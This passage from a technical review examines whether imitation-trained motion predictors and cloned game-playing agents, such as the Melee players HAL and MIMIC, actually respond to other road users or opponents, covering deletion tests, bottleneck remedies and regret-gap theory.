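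This measure can still miss a reaction. If the forecast moves from one metre left of the recorded path to one metre right of it, the error stays the same. Roelofs and colleagues also compare the forecasts directly. They draw the six predicted paths from before and after the deletion on a grid of half-metre squares, then divide the number of squares that both sets cross by the number that either set crosses. A result of 1 means no meaningful change, and 0 means no overlap. This comparison needs no recorded future, but it ignores the probabilities the model assigns to its paths. For a policy, the KL divergence between the action probabilities before and after the deletion also needs no recorded future, and it takes probabilities into account.

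### Deleting road users who don't matter

To judge whether a reaction is justified, the experimenter also needs to know which road users were relevant. Roelofs and colleagues had people watch 20-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of driving data, and mark every road user whose presence would influence a human driver. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if any one of them marked it. Even under this inclusive rule, only 13% of road users were relevant on average.

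They then deleted all the others and reran predictors trained to forecast the path of the car that made the recording, a task close to open-loop planning. The errors below are in metres, for the closest of six forecasts.

| Model | Average error, before → after | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 → 0.395 | 0.141 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 → 0.265 | 0.067 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 → 0.406 | 0.101 |

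The average error rose by only 3 to 6%, whereas the average absolute change was 26 to 38% of the original error. Most forecasts hardly changed, but some errors changed by more than a metre and a few by as much as 8 metres. MultiPath++ did better on 43% of scenes once the irrelevant road users were removed.

The models did respond more strongly to relevant road users than to irrelevant ones, though. Across six trained models, deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.131 metres on average, and deleting all the relevant ones changed it by 0.145. But there are usually far more irrelevant road users. When the experimenters deleted equal numbers of each, the change for irrelevant road users fell to 0.051 metres, so deleting relevant ones had almost three times the effect.

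Some of the altered forecasts were strange. In one, the car turned right in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models partly infer the road's path from the positions of other cars, although they also receive a map. Alternatively, the training data may have contained few nearly empty scenes. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training reduced one MultiPath++ model's average absolute change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and made its ordinary forecasts more accurate. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because the training both exposes the model to sparse scenes and discourages reliance on parked cars. Training on all of the data instead of a tenth of it also reduced the change, from 37% to 25% of the original error.

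### Whether the deleted road users were really irrelevant

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that some of these reactions may have been correct. The labellers were not expected to trace chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, they would mark only the car directly ahead of the driver, even though the first car's braking eventually affects the driver too. The labels also describe road users one at a time, while the main test deletes them as a group. In Rahimi and colleagues' pedestrian simulations, deleting more than two neighbours who were each irrelevant on their own often changed a pedestrian's path.

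Their simulator can replay a scene without one person, so it gives the true effect of that person's absence. They compared the true effects with the effects that six models predicted, each trained on scenes of 8 to 18 simulated pedestrians.

| Deleted pedestrian | Average error in the predicted effect, across six models |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.024 to 0.049 |
| Directly relevant | 0.330 to 0.723 |
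| Relevant only through someone else | 0.354 to 0.724 |

The contrast is partly due to the measure. An irrelevant pedestrian's true effect is close to zero, so a model that ignored everyone would score almost perfectly on the first row. But for AutoBots, the model examined most closely, the predicted effects were usually smaller than the true ones. In these simulations, the main fault was responding too weakly to relevant people, which is closer to ignoring them than to being misled by irrelevant ones.

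Both studies can be right. If each irrelevant neighbour shifts a forecast slightly, deleting thirty may change the forecast a lot even though deleting one will barely change it. Roelofs and colleagues found a smaller effect when they deleted fewer people, which fits this account. The simulated pedestrians also follow fixed avoidance rules, which may be easier to learn than the habits of real drivers.

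A more recent test has a related problem. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) held out the 15% of Waymo scenes with the most irrelevant road users and hid those road users from four predictors. The predictors' distance errors were 23 to 35% higher than on ordinary scenes. But a simple baseline that uses neither the map nor other road users also did 6% worse, so the held-out scenes must be harder in themselves. Running the predictors on the same scenes with all road users visible would show how much of the increase came from hiding some of them.

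Even with perfect labels, a forecaster could be right to use road users who don't influence the driver, because they can still be evidence of what the driver will do. This reason doesn't justify a policy in using them.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues moved from analysing groups of road users to analysing individuals. They used Shapley values to sort neighbours into "Super Agents", which improved the log loss, and "Confounding Agents", which worsened it. In QEANet, a small number of neighbours improved the log loss, while many others worsened it.

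They trained QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR and EDA on 20% of the Waymo data, five times each with different random seeds. They also trained BeTop, which forecasts two interacting road users jointly, three times on the full Waymo data. They then tested each model with no neighbours, with only the helpful neighbours, and with all neighbours. For BeTop, the two road users being forecast always stayed in the scene.

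| Model and data | Distance error: no neighbours | Helpful neighbours only | All neighbours | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 | 59% |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 | 46% |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 3% |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 | 3% |
| BeTop, Waymo | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 | 25% |

The last column gives the harm from the other neighbours as a share of the benefit from the helpful ones. The share is even larger when measured by log loss, which Jost and colleagues report for the nuScenes models. QEANet's loss was 21.0 with no neighbours, 18.3 with only the helpful ones and 20.1 with all of them, so the other neighbours cancelled two thirds of the benefit, compared with three quarters for LAformer.

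Jost and colleagues describe the two effects as nearly cancelling out, which fits the nuScenes models' log loss but not the results for MTR and EDA. MTR and EDA lost almost none of the benefit, and removing all neighbours raised their errors by 28% and 25%. On these scenes (limited to 24 road users to save computation), both models relied heavily on other road users, and doing so mostly helped. Part of the rise in error may have occurred because an empty road was unfamiliar, since neither model trained without neighbours.

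The harm in the nuScenes rows is probably exaggerated too, because using the recorded future to pick the helpful neighbours would lower the error even if their effects were random. So QEANet's 0.961 doesn't show what a better model could achieve. It does show that QEANet reacts to its neighbours, because if it ignored them, every contribution would be zero and no selection could lower the error.

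### The same scene, a different training run

If a neighbour helps because it influences the driver, it should help most models that have learned the task. QEANet's forecasts are partly random, so Jost and colleagues first repeated the calculation five times on a single trained network. Most neighbours were consistently helpful or consistently harmful. The researchers then compared five networks trained with different random seeds, and these agreed on whether a neighbour was helpful or harmful at close to the rate expected by chance.

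Each network therefore has its own stable reactions, but which neighbours improve its forecasts depends largely on chance in training. If a driving policy had the same fault, two copies trained on the same recordings could earn the same score but swerve for different cars.

Jost and colleagues' deletion test suggests that MTR prioritises relevant road users, although they conclude that it doesn't. Their comparison with human labels also appears to support that conclusion, because neighbours that people had marked as relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and irrelevant ones were at chance level.

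| Average absolute change in error after deleting | Relevant road users | Irrelevant road users |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |

The agreement figures measure how often a neighbour helps the forecast, and the deletion figures measure how much a neighbour affects it. Both results can hold if MTR reacts strongly to relevant road users but its reactions often move the forecast away from what the driver did. A large change after deleting a relevant road user may also be appropriate. A real driver would probably have behaved differently without that road user there, so the recorded path is no longer the right answer and a responsive model should move away from it.

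### Compression as a remedy

Jost and colleagues tried to stop a model from attending to the wrong people by using a conditional information bottleneck. The same principle might explain why a network would drop information about a rarely relevant opponent.

All five predictors encode the target and its neighbours, combine these encodings with the lanes, and then produce a forecast. The new module sits directly after the neighbours' encoding. It takes the target's encoding as context and compresses only the neighbours' encoding, keeping what helps to predict this target. It needs no human labels. Jost and colleagues had to set the weight on compression by hand, and searched values between 0.01 and 100.

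| Distance error on the full evaluation | Without the module | With it |
|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 1.042 |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| MTR | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| EDA | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 1.018 |

The module improved three models by 1 to 2% and made the other two worse by 3 to 4%. LAformer's log loss did improve, from 36.9 to 35.7. Oddly, with the module in place, LAformer's log loss was even lower (34.0) when its input included no neighbours. Jost and colleagues think LAformer gains little because its architecture concentrates on filtering lanes and uses neighbours less.

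Where the module helped, it may not have done so by making better use of neighbours. Jost and colleagues point out that QEANet improved about as much when tested without any neighbours as with them. They report that the benefit of seeing neighbours grew for MTR and EDA, but in their results EDA's benefit grew only from 0.168 to 0.171 metres, and MTR's shrank from 0.193 to 0.172. However, the harm from unhelpful neighbours fell in QEANet, by about a third in both distance error and log loss.

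The module also weakened reactions to all road users. In EDA, the average change after deleting irrelevant road users fell from 17.0% to 14.8%, and the change after deleting relevant ones fell from 72.7% to 65.6%, so the ratio between the two barely moved, from 4.3 to 4.4. Which neighbours were helpful still varied between training runs. One result in MTR was more encouraging: among relevant road users that helped in all five training runs, the average improvement in log loss rose from about 0.5 to about 3.

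Robustness scores need careful interpretation because a model that ignored everyone would pass any test that deletes irrelevant people, but would also fail to react to a pedestrian stepping into the road. By one measure, Wayformer's forecasts changed the least of the models Roelofs and colleagues tested, both when they deleted irrelevant road users and when they deleted relevant ones, so it may react less to people in general. Adding the bottleneck to LAformer made it about three times less sensitive to noise in its input but increased its distance error.

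*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) restricts the links between road users instead of compressing their features. A separate network estimates who influences whom, a penalty keeps the number of links small, and the predictor's attention passes only through the remaining links. The paper gives the example of two cars that drive alike until a junction, where the second turns left. A predictor that relied on their similarity would wrongly predict that the second car keeps following the first. The paper reports up to 54% better robustness to the deletion of irrelevant road users, with little loss of accuracy.

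Whether compression helps a policy probably depends on how much of its input about other agents is irrelevant. On a busy street, most of it is, so discarding some should do little harm. In a duel, the only other agent is the opponent, so a module that suppressed information about the opponent would remove less noise and be more likely to discard information the policy needs.

### Why the earlier models seemed to ignore their neighbours

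On nuScenes, Makansi and colleagues found that deleting all neighbours left Trajectron++'s distance error unchanged. Jost and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to helpful and harmful neighbours cancelling out. That could explain the unchanged error, but it doesn't explain the near-zero social interaction score well, because the score counts only the most helpful neighbour in each scene. If Trajectron++ had reacted to its neighbours as QEANet does, the score would have excluded the harmful ones and been clearly positive. So the finer measure doesn't account for the disagreement, and the older models probably made little use of other people.

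The data can't be the whole explanation, since QEANet and LAformer were also trained on nuScenes, and deleting all neighbours raised their errors by 6% and 8%. The newer architectures are the most likely reason, though the forecasting tasks may also have differed. QEANet's error was about twice Trajectron++'s, which suggests a harder task, perhaps with a longer horizon that gives other people more time to affect the motion being forecast. The Waymo models' much greater dependence on neighbours may reflect the data, the models or both, because Jost and colleagues ran no model on both datasets. Training Trajectron++ and QEANet on the same task, and computing both the interaction score and the average absolute change for each, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

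The interaction score would be less useful for a cloned fighting-game player, because the score takes a maximum over other agents and this player has only one opponent. If the opponent input improved the player's predictions on half the frames and worsened them equally on the other half, the score would be zero, the same as if the player ignored that input.

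## Evidence from agents that play games

Game-playing agents trained by imitation should provide the best evidence on whether imitating agents respond to others because, unlike motion predictors, they face the consequences of their actions. But their developers mostly report prediction losses and win rates, which don't isolate the opponent's influence. Nobody appears to have published the direct test for these agents, which is to swap the opponent in the agent's input. The indirect evidence is still useful, mainly because it rules out some easy conclusions both for and against responsiveness.

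### What winning 95% of matches shows

Eric Gu's Melee agent, HAL, is a transformer with 20 million parameters that learned from 3 billion frames of human play. According to Hamelink, it won about 95% of its matches against level 9, the game's strongest built-in opponent, with both sides playing the character Fox.

HAL almost certainly uses its opponent's position to some extent. Most attacks in Melee have a short range, so a player that didn't know where its opponent was would miss with many of them. But if the built-in player keeps approaching, even unaimed attacks will sometimes land. Hamelink adds that many people believe the level 9 built-in player follows hand-written decision rules, which would make it vulnerable to a fixed routine.

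To help separate these possibilities, an experimenter could feed HAL the opponent's numbers from another match during a live match and leave everything else unchanged. If HAL still won about 95% of the time, its wins never depended on seeing the opponent. If it started losing, the experimenter could restore the opponent's true position but keep the borrowed moves, to test whether HAL needed only the position. Some of the losses might come from the unfamiliar combination of inputs, as in any swap. An even simpler control is to play back the controller recording of an earlier win. A recording can't react to anything, so its win rate would show how much of the 95% a fixed routine could achieve.

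Shooting games give better evidence about whether clones respond to other players' positions. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021), Pearce and Zhu trained a clone on 4 million frames of screen images collected on online servers, plus a smaller set of expert play. The clone matched the game's medium-difficulty built-in players. To hit a moving enemy, a player nearly always has to turn towards the enemy's position on the screen, so the clone must have detected where enemies were and turned towards them. This counts against the idea that cloned players don't respond to other players. The clone's kills don't show whether it would take cover from someone aiming at it.

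### A Fox without its own controller history

Gu found that giving HAL its earlier controller inputs was key to good closed-loop play. In several driving experiments, however, policies drove better without their own history as input.

MIMIC shows how much controller history helps on recordings. The model card, *Upload MIMIC character checkpoints + model card*, describes four players, each trained to imitate humans playing one character. The first Fox player lacked controller history, and the developer retrained Fox with it later in April 2026.

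| | First Fox | Falco | Captain Falcon | Retrained Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller history in the input | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Games used for training | 17,319 | 9,110 | 9,404 | 31,030 |
| Frames read at a time | 256 | 256 | 256 | 180 |
| Validation loss | 2.27 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on buttons (F1) | about 59% | 88.2% | 89.9% | |
| Accuracy on the main stick (F1) | about 15% | 58.5% | 52.2% | |

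(F1 is a score that penalises both missed actions and false ones.)

Neither comparison isolates the controller history completely. The two Foxes play the same character, but the second had nearly twice as many games, read a shorter stretch of play and received extra inputs such as velocities. Falco and Captain Falcon are different characters, but their networks are almost identical to the first Fox's. The published settings differ only in the controller history and the run name, and the Fox network has 28,672 fewer weights, exactly the number needed to connect the 56 missing inputs to 512 units each. Falco also reached its much lower loss with about half as many games. Since both comparisons give a gap of about 1.6, the controller history very probably accounts for most of it. The developer has also reported that runs without this input generally end with a loss near 2.3.

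The losses aren't exactly in nats because the settings specify a "focal" loss for the buttons, which multiplies the ordinary loss by $(1-p)^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct button and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Frames that the network already predicts confidently therefore contribute very little to the loss. This resembles keyframe weighting, since the frames that a copying policy gets right are mostly the easy ones, so it may have weakened the incentive to copy. But it applies only to the buttons, and the stick depends most on history.

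A gap of 1.6 is very large for a single kind of input. In the earlier invented example, knowing whether an attack was coming improved the average loss by 0.019 nats. Even if the true figure were ten times as large, knowing the player's own last input would still improve the loss about eight times as much as knowing about the attack.

The first Fox plays only "slightly worse" than the others, according to the card, and still plays actively, according to the notes on that run. That is surprisingly far from three times worse, though these are the developer's impressions and the card gives no win counts. They suggest that much of what the history helps predict has little effect on a match. The main stick has 37 possible positions, and several of them often do the same thing, or nothing while the character is in the middle of a move. If a player's thumb rests slightly left of centre, a network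 can easily copy that position from the previous frame but would struggle to guess it from the state of the game. A network that can't copy it predicts much less accurately but may play almost as well.

The history also gives the policy information it needs. In Melee, holding the attack button doesn't repeat the attack, so a player has to let go and press again. A policy that can't tell whether it is already holding the button may keep holding it to no effect. This is probably partly why Gu found the history so important, and it makes the history more like a car's speed, which a driver needs to know, than its brake light.

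This evidence doesn't settle whether MIMIC's players have a copycat problem. The Fox that couldn't see its controller played no better, which suggests that copying isn't the players' main fault. But that Fox could still see its current move and its path over the last 256 frames, from which it could infer roughly what it had been pressing. It may have copied that instead, much as Lee's drone switched from copying its last command to copying its velocity.

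MIMIC's developer also found that an earlier version of the training data misaligned frames and inputs, so the game state given to the network had already been affected by the input it was supposed to predict. For example, if the human pressed the attack button, the character might already be attacking. A network trained on such data can score well by inferring the input from its own character's state, but that clue is missing when the network has to choose for itself. The developer fixed the alignment before training the players in the table. Anyone who tests a cloned player for responsiveness should check for this problem first, because it would make information about the opponent look less useful than it is.

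The card lists as a weakness that the players don't consistently go for "edge guards", in which a player attacks an opponent who has been knocked off the stage and is trying to get back. Yet they readily dash back and forth and string jumps and attacks together. In matches between two copies of the Falco player, a quarter to a half of its jumps ended in a wavedash, a slide that requires several precisely timed inputs. This pattern fits a player that has learned a routine and neglects its opponent, since an edge guard depends on where the opponent is, while a wavedash can be practised alone.

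The weak edge guarding fits other explanations too. The card also lists weak recoveries (a player's attempts to return to the stage), which depend at least as much on the player's own position as on the opponent's. Edge guards and recoveries are both rare compared with ordinary play on the stage, so a network that learns all rare situations badly would be weak at both, whether or not it responded to its opponent.

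### Hamelink's four players

Hamelink's thesis comes closest to an experiment on opponents, because it varies the opponents in the training matches. It uses three sets of recorded matches, each with 16,384 for training and 2,048 for validation. In one set both players use Fox, in another neither does, and in the third exactly one does. The thesis trains one agent on each of the first two sets and two on the third, one imitating the Fox players and the other imitating their opponents. All four agents use the same network architecture, which is smaller than Gu's. Each agent trained for 1,000 passes, and each pass used one random stretch of 256 frames from every match.

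Hamelink then measured how well each agent predicted human Fox players in mirror matches. The agent trained as Fox against other characters did almost as well as the one trained as Fox against Fox. The two agents trained as other characters had much higher losses. Their loss curves were nearly indistinguishable, although one had faced Fox in every match and the other never had.

So on recordings, it made little difference which opponents an agent had trained against. This fits the information explanation but doesn't measure the same thing, because every agent received information about its opponent. The comparison shows only that experience with one set of opponents transferred well to another. That would happen if the agents ignored their opponents, or if they responded to things that all opponents have in common, such as being close by. The change of opponent was also smaller than it sounds,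 because the most common opponent in the third set was Falco, whose moves closely resemble Fox's.

The results were very different in live play. With each of three characters, each agent played 100 mirror matches (both players use the same character) against a level 9 opponent. Hamelink then trained all four agents a little longer on Fox mirror matches (100 more passes at a lower learning rate) and tested them again.

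| Matches won out of 100, before → after extra training | Fox mirror | Falco mirror | Marth mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as Fox against Fox | 81 → 84 | 23 → 28 | 0 → 0 |
| Trained as Fox against others | 7 → 6 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Trained as others against Fox | 0 → 3 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Trained as others against others | 0 → 29 | 18 → 1 | 9 → 0 |

The first two agents had similar imitation losses on Fox mirrors, but the first won 81 of these matches and the second won 7. Match-to-match luck can't explain a gap that large, although win rates exaggerate the difference in skill because each player has four lives and a modest advantage on each life adds up over a match. The first agent took 1.47 lives for every one it lost and the second took 0.54, so they won about 60% and 35% of the lives contested.

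The gap looks like evidence that these agents respond to their opponents. An agent that ignores its opponent shouldn't be affected by whether it has met that opponent before. If the second agent played much worse against a Fox, it was presumably responding to the Fox.

That argument has two weaknesses. First, opponents also affect the agent's own state. Fox's attacks send a victim along particular paths into particular positions, and an agent that has never been hit by Fox may not know what to do from there, even if it ignores who hit it.

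The other problem is that the two agents learned from different demonstrations, which could give them very different win rates even if both ignored their opponents. Humans play Fox differently against different characters, because characters differ in weight and falling speed and the same hit sends them different distances. The best policy that ignores its opponent averages over the opponents in its recordings. A policy trained on Fox-versus-Fox matches would learn follow-up attacks that suit a Fox, whereas one trained on matches against other characters would aim those attacks where an average opponent would have landed, and would often miss a Fox. Less importantly, the recordings also differed in quality. The players whom the first agent imitated had won 55% of their matches, while those imitated by the second had won about 51%.

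Familiarity with the opponent is also a poor explanation of the rest of the table. In the Falco mirrors, both agents trained as Fox had to play a character they had never controlled. The first agent had never met Falco as an opponent but won 23 matches, while the second had met Falco more often than any other character and won 1. The extra training did not help either, though it gave the second agent about 420 million frames of practice at imitating Fox against Fox. Hamelink reports having no convincing explanation for that.

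The two agents trained on the third set did badly in all three tests, whichever side they had learned to imitate. One possible reason is that all three tests were mirror matches, which the third set excludes by definition. The set in which neither player is Fox must include some, since both players can choose Falco. The two agents may have reacted badly to an opponent playing their own character. If so, they do use information about their opponents, though in a way that no human demonstrated. But the second agent faced the same unfamiliar combination when it predicted the recorded Fox mirrors, and its loss there was almost as low as the specialist's. A fault in how the third set was prepared would also explain both agents' poor results, and the thesis gives no way to rule it out.

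The next step is to test the second agent in the matches it trained for, as Fox against a level 9 Falco or Marth, which Hamelink didn't do. If it also wins few of those, it is a weak player and the unfamiliar opponent had little to do with its 7% win rate. If it wins most of them, the opponent does matter, and changing the opponent's label from Fox to Falco in the network's input would show whether the label alone is responsible.

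Another pair of results shows that loss is a poor guide to how well an agent plays. After the extra training, the two agents that had started out as other characters had nearly the same loss on Fox mirrors, and each had closed more than three quarters of the gap to the specialist. One won 29 matches, while the other, which had trained against Fox from the start, won 3. Hamelink trained each agent three times and found consistent learning curves, but the thesis reports only one set of matches for each agent, so part of the difference in wins could come from chance in training.

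### When the demonstrators reacted

Human players take time to react, and a clone inherits the delay. *Super Smash Bros. 64 AI*, a project that cloned a player of an earlier game in the series, paired each screen image with an input that the human made within the next 0.05 seconds, or with no action if there was none. People need roughly 0.2 seconds to react to what they see, so an image paired with a block shows the opponent about 0.2 seconds after the moment that prompted the block.

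For a slow attack this hardly matters, because the swing is still visible and a clone can learn to block at that stage. Many attacks in Melee, however, land within 12 frames (0.2 seconds) of starting. A human who blocks one of them can't have reacted to it, and must have guessed from the distance between the players or from what the opponent usually does there. In those cases the opponent's position and recent habits are useful for prediction, and its current move adds almost nothing. Hamelink's and MIMIC's networks take several seconds of play as input, so they have access to such habits, unlike a network that receives a single image.

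Suppose an experimenter replaces an idle opponent with a punching one on the last three frames and finds that a cloned player's action probabilities don't change. The player may ignore its opponent, or it may have learned that humans don't react during the first 12 frames of a punch. The experimenter needs to let the punch run for at least 12 frames before deciding which is true.

### Copied enemies and copied partners

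Studies of other games provide weaker evidence. One group of researchers built a simplified version of *Fire Emblem Heroes*, a turn-based strategy game, in which the enemy learns to copy the person it plays against. The enemies imitated their players' defence well and their offence poorly. Retreating and attacking both depend on where the other side's units are, so an enemy that ignored those units should have trouble with both. The good defence may therefore mean that the enemies responded to the player. But a player may have retreated to the same safe corner in most matches, and an enemy could copy that without using the positions of the player's units. The enemies' training also combined cloning with rewards and an adversarial model trained to distinguish their play from the human's, so they are only partly comparable with the Melee agents.

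*Overcooked* is a cooperative game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to stay out of each other's way. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning to train other agents to play alongside these imitators. The second group worked better with real people than agents that had trained only with copies of themselves, and the researchers attribute the gain to the agents adapting to the human.

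That is evidence about the agents trained by reward, but it is almost no evidence about whether the clones adapted to anyone. A clone that walked its usual route to the stove regardless of its partner would still be a good training partner, because it moves as people do and the other cook can learn to go around it. The kitchen's score doesn't show whether the clone adapted either, because both cooks share the score and can do well even if only one of them adapts. An experimenter could test the clone by pairing it with a cook that follows a fixed script, then changing the script so that the cook blocks the clone's route.

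### A test that the two Foxes allow

MIMIC's developer has published trained weights and the files needed to prepare the inputs, so others could run an input swap on these players without training anything. The two Foxes are especially useful for testing the shortcut explanation because only one of them receives its own controller history.

The experimenter would take recorded Fox matches, choose critical frames by the game's rules, and replace the opponent's recent position and moves with those of an opponent who isn't attacking. If the controller history makes a network respond less to the opponent, the first Fox's action probabilities should change more than the retrained one's. If neither changes much, the history isn't the cause, and information about the opponent probably improved the training score too little for either network to learn to use it. Both agents' probabilities might also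 change a good deal without the agents shielding or dodging more often when an attack is coming. They would then resemble the traffic predictors that react to other road users in unhelpful ways.

The first Fox is much less certain of its actions, which would complicate the comparison because an uncertain policy's probabilities can shift more easily. The experimenter should therefore compare each Fox's response with its own response to some other change, such as moving it to a different stage. The Foxes also differ in their data and other inputs. Training a new pair that differs only in the controller history would remove that problem, and it takes hours for a network this size.

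## Why matching demonstrations does not settle the reply to a new opponent

A player trained to imitate recorded fights may be attending closely to its opponent even if it blocks every punch and falls for every throw. If nobody in the recordings tried a throw, the player had no chance to learn the reply, and how it responds to throws doesn't affect its training loss. A spectator could easily mistake this player for one that ignores its opponent.

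### Two policies with the same perfect score

In each round of an invented zero-sum game, the opponent begins a high punch, a low punch or a grab, slowly enough for the agent to see which. The agent then blocks high, blocks low or jumps. Blocking a punch at the right height leaves the score unchanged, and jumping away from a grab wins the agent a point. Any other reply loses the agent a point.

The recorded opponent never grabs, because the demonstrator always replies correctly and grabbing would only lose the opponent points. The opponent punches high in half the rounds and low in the other half.

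| Opponent's move | Share of recorded rounds | The jumper | The blocker | Best opponent-blind policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High punch | 50% | Blocks high | Blocks high | Blocks high or low at random |
| Low punch | 50% | Blocks low | Blocks low | Blocks high or low at random |
| Grab | 0% | Jumps | Blocks low | Blocks high or low at random |
| Training loss per round | | 0 | 0 | 0.69 nats |

The jumper and the blocker both match the demonstrations perfectly, and more recordings of the same two players would never distinguish them. Both respond to their opponent, since swapping a high punch for a low one completely changes what each does. But over ten rounds against an opponent that only grabs, the jumper wins ten points and the blocker loses ten.

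The opponent-blind policy has a worse loss only because the recorded opponent varied its punches. If that opponent had always punched high, a policy that always blocked high would have scored perfectly. Recordings with too little variety among opponents can therefore cause both faults, because they omit some of the right replies and let a policy match the demonstrations without using what the opponent does.

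*Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze in which this happens. Two players race down separate corridors. Whoever reaches an end first wins the points marked there, and the other loses the same number. The first player can reach ends worth 4 or 64, and the second can reach ends worth 1, 16 or 256. The first player goes for 4 if it sees the second heading for 16, goes for 64 if it sees the second heading for 256, and otherwise stands still.

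In the recordings, the second player always headed for 256, so the clone of the first player always went for 64, even though the player it copied was watching its opponent. Wu and colleagues then trained a new second player against the clone. It learned to head for 16, which won 16 points against the clone but lost 4 against the real first player.

In another version of the maze, the real first player always went for 64, and the recordings showed it doing so against two different moves. Its clone also went for 64 every time, this time correctly. So a clone that never varies its behaviour may be copying a demonstrator that never reacted, or one whose reactions the recordings didn't capture.

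### The value gap and the regret gap

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, give two measures that separate the jumper from the blocker. They write about a coordinator that recommends actions to a group, such as a navigation app that recommends routes to drivers, but the measures also work for two cloned players. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s expected total reward when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$. With $\pi_E$ for the demonstrators and $\hat\pi$ for their copies, the value gap is

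$$\max_i \big(J_i(\pi_E) - J_i(\hat\pi)\big).$$

This is the most that any player loses when copies replace the demonstrators and everyone keeps to the copied behaviour. The regret of a joint policy is the most that any one player could gain by deviating from it alone:

$$R(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\phi}\big(J_i(\pi_{\phi}) - J_i(\pi)\big),$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the same joint policy except that player $i$ follows the deviation $\phi$. The regret gap is $R(\hat\pi) - R(\pi_E)$.

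Suppose the blocker plays ten rounds against an exact copy of the recorded opponent. The value gap is zero, because the copied opponent never grabs. The demonstrators' regret is also zero, since neither could gain by changing only its own play. But an opponent facing the blocker could gain ten points by grabbing every time, so the regret gap is 10. In a hundred-round match, the regret gap would be 100 and the value gap would still be zero.

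Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts, which show why a small value gap gives no protection. For the deviating player,

$$J(\hat\pi_\phi) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\hat\pi_\phi) - J(\pi_{E,\phi})\big] + \big[J(\pi_{E,\phi}) - J(\pi_E)\big] + \big[J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

For an opponent that switches to grabbing, the numbers are

$$10 - 0 = [10-(-10)] + [-10-0] + [0-0].$$

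The first bracket compares the copy with the demonstrator in matches where the opponent grabs, and the recordings contain no such matches. The middle bracket depends only on the demonstrators, who would have punished the grabs. The last bracket is the opponent's share of the value gap, which cloning reduces. Training can bring the last bracket to zero while leaving the first as large as the game allows.

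The problem extends beyond the invented game. Tang and colleagues prove that there is a game in which the copies visit every situation and choose every action exactly as often as the demonstrators, yet the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the match. They also prove that the two gaps are equivalent in single-agent imitation, so the problem doesn't arise there.

Regret assumes the most damaging opponent, though. Against people who rarely grab, the blocker might do perfectly well for years.

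### What better coverage would change

One remedy is for the recordings to cover every situation. Suppose each one makes up at least a fraction $\beta$ of the demonstrations. Tang and colleagues show that the regret gap of a cloned policy is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{\epsilon\, u\, H}{\beta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the clone's average error on the demonstrations, $H$ is the length of the match and $u$ limits how much a single step can cost the demonstrators. The division by $\beta$ allows for the possibility that the clone makes all its errors in the rarest situation. If grabs occur in 1% of recorded rounds and the clone's average error is 0.1%, it could still get 10% of grabs wrong. If grabs occur in only 0.1% of rounds, it could get every one wrong.

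A few recorded grabs therefore satisfy the coverage condition without guaranteeing much. They also contribute very little to the average loss, so the information explanation applies here too, and a network may fail to learn a reply that the recordings contain.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows that the important situations for a clone to cover are those an opponent would bring about if it played as well as possible against the clone, rather than every situation. The paper studies demonstrators in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by deviating alone, and measures how far the copies are from one (the Nash gap). Its bound on the Nash gap for cloning is proportional to a "concentrability coefficient", which compares how often the best-playing opponent would reach each situation with how often the recordings contain it. The bound is also inversely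 proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, so if the coefficient is ten times larger, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many recordings.

In the invented game the coefficient is infinite, because the opponent that does best against the blocker always grabs and the recorded opponent never does. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method limited to recordings, there is a game of this kind where its policies remain exploitable, even with unlimited recordings and an exact model of how actions change the state of the game.

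*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that a small cloning error does guarantee a small Nash gap in games where each demonstrator's policy is the best one whatever the others do. A deviating player then can't do better than to play as its demonstrator did, which keeps the match close to what the recordings contain. Fighting games are unlikely to qualify, because the best move usually depends on what the opponent does.

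### Asking the expert

The alternative is to ask the expert what it would do in situations missing from the recordings. Tang and colleagues give a method that does this for every possible deviation, but Freihaut and colleagues point out that the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. They instead train an opponent to find the situations where the copy and the expert disagree most, and ask the expert about those.

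Halving the permitted Nash gap multiplies the number of questions its guarantee requires by 256, whereas ordinary cloning needs only four times as many recordings when the coefficient is finite. So asking questions is mainly worthwhile when the recordings contain few or no examples of important situations.

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to games with too many states to list in a table. It describes each state and action by $d$ numbers, called features. It defines a linear Markov game as one in which a player's expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear functions of these features as long as the other player follows its expert policy. A clone can then reuse a reply from recorded states in unrecorded states with similar features, and the coverage condition applies to features instead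 of states.

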